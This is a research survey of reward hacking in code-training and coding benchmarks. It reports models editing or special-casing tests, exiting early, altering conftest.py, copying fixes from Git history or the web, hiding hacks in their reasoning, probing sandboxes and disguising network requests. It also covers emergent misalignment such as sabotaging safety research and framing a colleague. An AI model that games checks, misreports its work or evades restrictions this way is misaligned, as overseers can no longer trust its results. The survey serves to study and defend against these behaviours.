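A *heuristic* is a program that passes many of the tests without solving the problem, for example by trying every possibility for small inputs and printing a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues don't count heuristics as reward hacking, since they can be an honest best effort. The difference matters little for a training reward, because a heuristic that passes is still a false positive.

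Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the contrast suggests that poor grading can cause hard-coding. When a problem has many correct answers and an exact-match test accepts only an arbitrary one of them, an agent that has solved the problem still fails, and copying the expected answer is almost the only way to pass.

The hidden tests were mediocre at detecting programs that pass without computing the answer. Of the fourteen programs that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed the hidden tests. No hard-coded program passed them on the ordinary problems, so hidden tests are a reasonable filter for plain hard-coding.

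Hiding tests from the model gives the reward limited protection during training. If the tests count towards the reward, the model gets information about them with every attempt. If they don't count, they can only be used to detect problems.

Gabor and colleagues tested newer models in a common set-up and found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked unusually often on ordinary problems and that later Claude reasoning models hacked less. They caution that a better model also solves more of a fixed set of problems without hacking, so its hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

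### ImpossibleBench: tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks so that a correct program can't pass. They had a model change the expected result of one test or add a test that contradicts an existing one. Every pass therefore means that the model being tested cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, although its instructions were to stop and report flawed tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with one changed test, it passed only 2.9%. These figures don't estimate how often models cheat on normal tasks, where an honest solution usually passes.

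They are closer to what happens when a training suite contains a wrong test that the model can see. Under a pass-all reward, correct programs score 0, and a program with a special case for the wrong test scores 1. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on problems of this kind, and its instructions included hints about hard-coding and early exit. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking in nearly 100% of its attempts after at most 24 training steps.

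Models differed in how they cheated on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including overriding the equality operator, writing special cases for particular tests, and adding counters so that a function returns different results on successive calls. Making test files read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1 and didn't prevent the other methods. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models solved fewer of the original tasks.

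On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, the rate of cheating depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when told to implement the function and pass all tests without modifying them. When they were told to stop and explain any flawed test instead, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, an explicit option to hand the task to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

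Another fix is to have a language model read each program and look for cheating. This worked very well on EvilGenie's ordinary problems, with one false alarm from GPT-5 and no known misses. On ImpossibleBench, the reviewing models caught 86 to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the task was to stop using outdated option names, but a changed test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and called this backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

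### How models learn the hacks in training

A hack can earn reward only if a model tries it at least once. Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find the hacks unaided, so MacDiarmid and colleagues either described the hacks in the model's instructions or trained the model beforehand on *synthetic documents*, such as invented blog posts and research papers that mention them.

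Golechha and colleagues repeated both versions with open models and CodeContests problems. When the instructions described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack in most runs. GRPO and similar methods would be expected to produce this result, since the reward depends on the test report and not on whether the model follows instructions. When the models instead learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

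Difficult problems helped the hacks spread. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after they moved from APPS to CodeContests and kept problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. A hack on an easy problem competes with programs that compute the answer and earn the same reward, but on a hard problem it may be the only program in the group that earns any.

Hu and colleagues trained four open models on 1,461 hard CodeContests problems for 500 steps. When the instructions described the hacks, the share of programs that passed the ordinary grader rose while the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero, so a trainer who looked only at the reward would have thought the model was getting steadily better at programming.

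The models' written reasoning does not reliably reveal hacks either. In the runs with synthetic documents, the reasoning left out the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of the Qwen models' hacks and nearly all of the Llama and Gemma models' hacks. Golechha and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they penalised a model for straying from its original behaviour, a common way of stabilising training. The model still hacked, but its reasoning more often described an ordinary attempt to solve the problem.

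### Effects on other behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues' main finding was that the models that learned these hacks also behaved badly outside programming. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder case from OpenAI, in which a version of o3-mini that learned to hack unit tests became more deceptive about its use of tools.

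Later results vary widely. In one test that Golechha and colleagues used, the model works for a trading firm and can frame a human colleague for a legal violation to gain influence. Their worst model did so in 71% of trials, but it averaged 14.8% across all their tests, and many other models that hacked scored far lower. Yudelson and Ivanov found practically no broad misalignment in GPT-OSS 120b or Kimi K2.5, although both came to hack often and discovered the hacks without synthetic documents or hints.

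It isn't clear why these results differ. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a set of separate tricks because the environments required many kinds of hack, whereas three hacks that always work may encourage a model to see itself as a cheat. The synthetic documents may also connect hacking with bad character. The choice of model alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because both of their models become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of insecure code.

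Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that reduced misalignment in Anthropic's experiments: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this environment, so that it has no reason to connect the hack with disobedience or malice. The model still learns to hack, so the method limits the side effects without reducing the false positives.

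Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect in their environment. Models trained with inoculation prompts hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit, but their rates of misalignment were low to begin with, so they could easily have missed one.

In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model said it accepted this view and defended it in debates, but after learning to hack it became more misaligned than a model without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

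In a second experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and the model gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents at this scale can add an association but can't reliably undo one the model already has. They tested only one model and one environment, and larger quantities of documents might work better.

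### Hacks that pass from one agent to another

A model can also pick up a hack without any training of its own, by reading another model's code. Hu and colleagues took two of their trained models, one that mostly altered `conftest.py` and one that mostly exited early. They showed ten passing programs from one of these models to another model, which then had to solve a different problem. The first two columns of figures show how often its programs hacked the grader successfully:

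| Model that read the programs | Altered `conftest.py` | Early exit | After failing at first (`conftest.py`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that models copy the configuration file more often because it looks like part of a normal test setup, while a bare exit call has no obvious purpose. The last column covers only problems where the first attempt failed and the model could revise its program after seeing the test errors. GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt but did so in a quarter of these cases, so checking first attempts alone would have missed most of its hacking.

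They also worked out when a hack spreads through a chain of models, each of which sees k passing programs from the one before. Let x be the share of those programs that are hacks, θ the probability that a model copies the hack after seeing one example, and u the probability that it passes honestly after seeing none. If x is small, the chance of seeing a hack is about kx, so the model writes a hack with probability kxθ and an honest solution with probability close to u. The share of hacks among the next set of passing programs is then

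$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\, x$$

Suppose each model sees five programs and copies a hack 10% of the time. Each step then multiplies the share of hacks by about 0.6 on easy problems (u = 0.8), so they die out, and by 2.5 on hard problems (u = 0.2), so they spread. In experiments with hard problems, the early exit spread among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive over time.

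When Hu and colleagues asked each model to check whether its own program really solved the problem, all of them submitted fewer hacks, but most still submitted some. Using a separate model as the reviewer worked better, and several reviewers let through almost no hacks. But even those reviewers rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers accepted more hacks when told that the program had passed the ordinary grader.

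## Repository tasks: copying the fix instead of writing it

The programs that exited early or altered the test report in Anthropic's environments were wrong, so a stricter grader could reject them. But on a task from a real software project, a model can earn the same reward with correct code that somebody else wrote. Most such tasks come from bugs that the project's developers fixed long ago, and the model can copy their fix if it can still access it.

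### How a bug fix becomes a task

A *repository* is a software project's code together with its recorded history. Users report bugs as *issues*, and a developer repairs one by submitting a *patch*, a set of changes to the code that often includes new tests. People who build tasks from these records do the following:

1. They restore the code to its state just before the patch.
2. They give the model this code and the text of the issue, but not the tests.
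3. They apply the model's patch and run two sets of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after it, so they catch patches that break something else.

The best-known collection is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023 and draws on 12 Python projects. A model solves a task only if every test in both sets passes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Training can use the same rule. In CodeWorld, a training set described in *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model adds a feature to a project and gets a reward of 1 if all tests in both sets pass and 0 otherwise.

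### Where the original fix survives

Git, the program that records most projects' history, stores each saved state as a *commit*. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* why fixes often survive in Git's storage. Task builders usually copy the whole project and then go back to the commit before the fix. This changes the visible files, but the later commits stay in storage, and deleting the branch that leads to them doesn't erase them. A model that finds the right commit can print the fix with one command, `git show`.

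Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei trained and evaluated 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and saw them copy fixes from several places. On one SWE-bench task, the model printed the fix from the Git history. In CodeWorld, it copied the finished feature from `build/lib`, a directory that Python's packaging tools create when they build a project. In FeatureBench, a benchmark of similar tasks, it copied the code from a parallel source directory and then repaired the broken imports.

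In one early training run, 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts involved copying of this kind, but 42.84% of the rewarded attempts did, so an attempt that copied was about five times as likely to earn the reward as one that didn't. The tasks were hard. A model used for screening had failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. On such a task, the copied fix may be the only success in its group, as with other hacks.

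Stronger tests can't detect a copied fix. Task builders check their tests by running them on the original fix, so a faithful copy passes any valid test they could add. The copied code is correct, so accepting it isn't a false positive. But training then reinforces searching for an existing answer, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### Attempts in a sealed environment

Since the tests can't reveal copying, researchers have to examine what the model did. Gui recorded the reasoning and commands of eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model tried each task three times. Gui had removed later commits, blocked the network and made the files read-only, so models could only propose a plan. The study therefore counts attempts to recover the fix, at three levels of severity:

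| Severity | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Looks for the fix in commits later than the starting point, or online | `git log origin/master` |
| High | Searches Git's raw storage, including commits that no branch leads to | `git fsck --unreachable` |
| Critical | Searches the rest of the machine for newer code or hidden tests, or probes the sandbox | `find / -name bond_main.c` |

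Gui doesn't count a routine look at the full history, or code that the model remembers from its training.

Nearly every model tried to recover a fix, and all but two tasks had at least one attempt. Those two were trivial edits that corrected an email address in a copyright notice and added a file type to a list. On a harder task in the kernel's networking code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be present. It searched Git's storage, tried to reach kernel.org and looked for cached source packages, then stopped searching and wrote its own plan.

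Gui reports no overall rate, and the classification probably flags some honest work. For example, Gui classifies listing the machine's installed headers as critical, although a kernel programmer might do it for ordinary reasons. Gui allows for this on only one task, a build-system task. The study is better evidence that the behaviour is widespread than of how often it occurs.

Gui's explanation is that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. The CodeWorld figures show how that could happen, but Gui didn't train any models, so the explanation is untested.

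Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem is too broad, although Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempts that Gui regards as cheating. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at the coding company Cursor, used an auditing model to read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix. Opus 4.8 found it on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the Git history in 9%. The set-up evidently matters a great deal, and Jain notes that attempts to retrieve the fix increased when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

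### Scores after the source is gone

Jain measured how much copying adds to a score by hiding the Git history until grading and limiting the network to sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Gui's environment can't provide this comparison because it was sealed from the start.

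The score falls less than the amount of copying would suggest. If Opus 4.8 copied 63% of its successes, it copied fixes on about 55% of all tasks, yet closing the sources lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently solve about three quarters of the copied tasks some other way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio for a model that copied fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. In training, however, copying is harmful even when the model could have written its own fix, because the reward reinforces searching for an existing one.

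Removing only the later Git history has a smaller effect, which also depends on the set-up. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 57.45% to 50.58%, and lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3 to 4 points. When Jain blocked access to both the history and the web, Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

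At NVIDIA, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, separated the effect of the network from that of the instructions. They gave three open models 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, with later commits removed throughout. In some runs they added an instruction to write an independent solution, without using upstream code, later commits or remembered fixes:

| Model | Condition | Attempted a shortcut | Solved with a shortcut | Solved in total |
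|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network open | 60.7% | 35.7% | 80.6% |
| | Network closed | 58.7% | 15.2% | 71.2% |
| | Network open, with instruction | 14.2% | 2.9% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network open | 84.7% | 63.9% | 87.7% |
| | Network closed | 83.3% | 18.6% | 75.1% |
| | Network open, with instruction | 9.8% | 2.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network open | 90.1% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
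| | Network closed | 91.0% | 26.3% | 76.9% |
| | Network open, with instruction | 13.8% | 5.7% | 76.9% |

Closing the network barely changed how often the models tried to copy the fix, but far fewer attempts succeeded. The instruction prevented most attempts, and the models then solved about as many tasks as they did with the network closed. The instruction works well for an evaluation, but it may stop working during training, since the models at the UK AI Security Institute learned other hacks despite being told not to use them.

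Ludwig and colleagues used the same three language models they were testing to judge, by majority vote, whether an attempt was a shortcut. On Qwen's attempts, people agreed with the panel 87.8% of the time about whether the model had tried a shortcut and 82.3% of the time about whether the shortcut had worked. The differences in the table are much too large for errors of that size to explain, but the small percentages in the rows with the instruction are less certain.

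### Removing the sources

After finding the copied code, Zhang and colleagues removed the Git history that exposed fixes, the build files, the installed copies of the projects and the parallel source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored them before grading to address the separate problem of edited tests. They don't report how often models copied fixes afterwards.

A list of known leaks is rarely complete. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (MIRI, 2026) mentions that when the developers of Qwen blocked certain GitHub actions, their agents tried other commands. Jain describes a subtler leak in a task on jq, a program for processing data. The machine had a newer version of jq installed, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and looked for the fix.

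Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, therefore block every network connection except the one to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, but the block still stopped it. Some agents that couldn't download a package forged one outside their patch. This made the tests pass on the agent's machine but didn't affect the official grade, because the researchers apply only the patch to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there.

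None of this stops a model from reproducing a fix it remembers. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a task's number and part of a sentence from its description, the model reproduced the core of the original fix. Memory probably also explains most of the successful shortcuts in Ludwig and colleagues' runs with the network closed. New tasks protect better. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, the same three models still tried shortcuts in 56% to 89% of attempts under the ordinary instructions, but shortcuts solved the task in no more than 8% of attempts.

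### Wrong patches that pass

Stronger tests help against ordinary false positives, which occur in repository tasks as well as programming contests. The tests that come with a patch are meant to check that patch, so they can miss mistakes in a different one.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that engineers had screened). They ran these tests on the original fix and on coding agents' patches that had passed the official tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

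One task concerns a function that fits a curve to points and should ignore points with missing values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from the x and y lists separately, then raises an error if the lists have different lengths. The patch passes the official test because both lists in that test have missing values. A test with a value missing only from x exposes the mistake. If each list is missing one value, but in different rows, the lengths match, and the patch would pair x and y values from different points without warning.

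Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Among the patches that had passed those tests, 170 of 599 in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%) were wrong. They also repaired the software that reads test results from the log, which had sometimes mistaken a line of description for a test name. Together, the tests they added and the repaired software exposed 345 wrong patches.

The effect on scores was small. The leading agent on Verified lost 7 of its 275 solved tasks, or 2.5%. That is a minimum, because the method covers only tasks that some agent had solved, and GPT-4o may have missed many mistakes.

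Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for wrong patches that pass the tests and found them for 28.5% of 49 tasks from Verified and 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks. Across 134 submissions to Verified, models scored 14 points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on others of the same rated difficulty. Some of that gap may come from wrong patches that pass, but loose tests also reject fewer correct patches.

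### Correct patches that fail

Tests written for one patch can also demand details that only that patch has. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from Verified that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. A task from the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch with any other name fails.
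- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't mention. One patch to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the model sees only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. That percentage is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed.

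Tests that require names the issue doesn't specify give copying an advantage. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Pylint task. Seven repair the bug correctly but choose other names, and one copies the original patch from the Git history. Only the copy earns the reward, so training discourages the seven independent solutions, much as it does when exact match accepts only one of several right answers. A model that remembers the fix has the same advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't specify.

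OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249. The engineers were more likely than the agents to report tests that were too weak.

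Dan and colleagues repaired the same benchmark, and their changes show how varied the defects are:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something that the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are insufficient | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
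| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean 66% of the grades were wrong. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Some grading faults did reject correct work. In 44 runs, the agent had updated a data file that the hidden tests also change, so the grader couldn't install the tests and failed the patch.

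When the instructions omitted a requirement, Dan and colleagues added the required behaviour without describing how the original patch implemented it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then had to solve the task from the new instructions and pass the hidden tests. The missing requirement was often small. In one task, about listing installed Mac applications, the expected name was `Sample`, but models reported `Sample.app`. No model had solved the task before Dan and colleagues added the instruction to remove `.app`, and all five models tested afterwards solved it.

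When the tests were at fault, Dan and colleagues usually discarded the task. One such task asked for a cache, but its tests checked only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything passed.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on this review. At the same rate, reviewing the 7,785 bug-fixing tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected for training would take about 4,300 hours. Agents can do part of the work by attempting the tasks. When Dan and colleagues had a language model examine failed attempts, it flagged 39 tasks that an earlier comparison of the instructions, tests and original fixes had missed.

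## How wrong rewards affect training: Themis and experiments with added errors

Checking every training task by hand takes too long, so developers have to accept some wrong rewards. Researchers disagree about how much harm these do, mostly because their experiments tested different kinds of error. In some experiments, models learned almost normally with a fifth of the verdicts reversed. In others, a grader that rarely made mistakes at the start of training still ruined the model.

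### Errors and the average reward

Suppose a share p of a model's programs is correct. Let TPR be the true positive rate, and let FPR be the share of wrong programs that the grader accepts, which is 1 minus the true negative rate. Correct programs then add TPR · p to the average reward, and wrong ones add FPR · (1 − p), so

$$\text{mean reward} = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,p$$

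With a perfect grader, the mean reward equals p, the share of programs that are correct. With an imperfect one, each extra percentage point of correct programs raises the mean reward by only TPR − FPR points, where TPR and FPR are the shares of correct and wrong programs that the grader accepts. DeepSeek-V3.2's judges in ScaleBox accepted 90.0% of correct submissions and 13.5% of wrong ones, so each extra point would raise the mean reward by 0.765 points. The mean reward falls as p rises only if the grader accepts wrong programs at a higher rate than correct ones.

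As GPT-Neo's results on APPS showed, though, most rewarded programs can be wrong when correct ones are rare. With a grader that accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, only 34% of the rewarded programs are correct if the model is right 5% of the time:

| Programs that are correct | Rewarded programs that are correct | Advantage gap compared with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 90% |
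| 20% | 71% | 85% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 9% | 79% |

The last column shows how much higher the average advantage is for a correct program than for a wrong one, using GRPO with groups of eight. The gap stays large even in the bottom row, where 91% of the rewarded programs are wrong. A correct program always gets the reward, while each wrong one has only a one in ten chance of it, so over many groups training still favours correct programs. This assumes that the grader errs at random on each wrong program.

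### When the same wrong program always passes

A test suite's errors are *systematic*, meaning that they depend on what the program does rather than on chance. If a suite has no negative numbers, a program that mishandles only negative numbers passes every time. An FPR of 10% may therefore mean that the grader always accepts one kind of mistake and rejects all others.

A simple model shows the difference. On some problem, 1% of a model's programs are correct, 3% share a mistake that the tests miss, and 96% contain mistakes that the tests catch. At each training step, double the weight of the two accepted types, then rescale so that the shares add up to 100%:

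| Step | Mean reward | Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | 57% | 14% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 24% | 97% |
| Limit | 100% | 25% | 100% |

The reward reaches 100% while three quarters of the programs are wrong. Correct programs and accepted wrong programs earn the same reward, so their ratio never changes. If the errors were random but still occurred at a 3% rate, 89% of programs would be correct after ten steps, and eventually almost all of them would be. A developer who measured the false positive rate before training would get 3% in both cases.

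The model assumes that a type's growth depends only on its reward, that no new types appear, and that training on other problems has no effect. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives more detailed equations for GRPO, in which growth also depends on how common a type already is. Among equally rewarded types, the most common one eventually takes over. In this example, that would be the wrong type, but it would be the correct type if the two starting shares were swapped. Training on other problems may help, because a correct method usually works on them too, while their test suites may catch a mistake that one suite misses.

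### Random errors in code training

Rad and colleagues' main theory assumes that all wrong programs have the same chance of being accepted. It predicts that errors slow training but don't change its final result, as long as TPR is higher than FPR. If the difference is 0.5, training should take about twice as many steps as without errors.

To test this, they trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, changing the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems at the first attempt:

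| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Difference | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As predicted, the model improved whenever the difference was positive and collapsed when it was negative. The prediction that noisy runs eventually catch up remains untested because training stopped after 1,410 steps. By then, the errors in the second row had reduced the model's improvement by more than a quarter, so a developer with a fixed budget would have a worse model.

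The two rows with a difference of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this for hard problems. If 12.8% of programs are correct and each group has eight, the average advantage gap is 0.75 when the grader rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.60 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. For problems that the model solves 87.2% of the time, the two figures are reversed, so false negatives should do more harm.

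The most optimistic results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of simple Python tasks, and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and the reward was the share passed, with a penalty for answers that contain no code block. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of 16 programs, with a fresh random draw each time:

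| Groups inverted | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 88.0% |
| 40% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |

The untrained model scored 48.7%. Inverting a fifth of the groups therefore did almost no harm, although the uncertainty is larger than the differences. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on scores late in training runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model improved even with half the groups inverted, partly because the penalty for missing code blocks stayed correct.

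Whole-group inversion is an unusually mild error. It turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group without changing its size. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its normal size. To make this error, a real grader would have to accept every wrong program in a group and reject every correct one. Weak tests instead accept one wrong program in a group while rejecting others.

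A smaller experiment by Plesner and colleagues, which inverted each program's result with a probability of 10%, comes closer to that. The best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.5% to 86.6% for GLM4 9B. Each of these settings had only one or two runs, but the scores fell further than when 30% of whole groups were inverted.

The likely reason is that GRPO magnifies isolated errors. In a group of 16 correct programs, wrongly rejecting one gives it an advantage of −3.87, while wrongly rejecting all 16 leaves every advantage at zero. All-correct groups become common as a model masters easy tasks.

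### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test run with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, even as the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so false negatives alone can't explain the difference. The cause is uncertain because there was only one run per judge, but the pattern is consistent with the model learning to write programs that the small judge overrates.

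Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors under tighter control. They used sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 instead of programs, so that they always knew the right answer. With a correct grader, their two models went from solving about 20% of the sums to about 90%. The researchers then added one systematic error at a time:

| Error in the grader | Effect on training |
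|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower, but the model still improves |
| Accepts answers within a wide relative tolerance | The score stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | The score stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | The score falls almost to zero |

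Both models learned to avoid the false negatives. When the grader rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

False positives did more damage because a model can collect them on purpose. With the wide tolerance, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost every attempt earned a reward and little remained to learn from. (The tolerances were 10% and 100% of the answer, far looser than the APPS grader's.)

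The two keywords had different effects because they came with different kinds of answer. A model that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, invented its output and gave that as the answer. In tests with many other phrases, the damage depended on how common a phrase was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse, while rare phrases that did so gradually disappeared.

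The grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well training went. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance range so that the grader accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to miss in one direction.

Their survey of earlier work shows that even random errors in mathematics have given mixed results. Lv and colleagues (2025) reported little loss with up to 40% of verdicts flipped, while Cai and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect, which they could reverse by correcting the training method. In other experiments, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that replacing the stored answers with random ones made training collapse, but using another model's wrong answers only reduced the gains.

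### Weak tests in real training sets

Added errors are easy to measure, but they may not resemble errors from real test suites. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA training recipe, reports two experiments with real test suites, both using a pass-all reward.

In the first, the developers added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed. The model's score stopped improving early. They suspect that the model stopped using correct algorithms after the faulty tests rejected them.

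In the second experiment, they added problems with weak tests, including unfiltered data from sources such as DeepCoder's training set. The score dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect that the model had learned to ignore special cases or to write slow programs that try every possibility. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary weak tests can reverse progress, but it consists only of training curves, with no error rates. The added problems may also have differed from the originals in other ways.

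A follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), notes that wrong rewards are generally more common in code than in mathematics. The developers therefore train the model on mathematics first, which they found makes later code training more stable.

Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, set out to explain how false positives and slow positives damage training. Their experiment compares whole training sets, however, so it can't separate the two. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on KodCode, a set of synthetic problems with weak tests, and on TACO:

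| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 57.2% |
| KodCode, 10,000 random problems | 16.4% | 56.7% |
| KodCode, filtered | 17.5% | 57.7% |
| KodCode, filtered, with Themis tests | 19.4% | 58.8% |
| TACO with its own tests | 18.7% | 57.9% |
| TACO with Themis tests | 20.1% | 59.4% |

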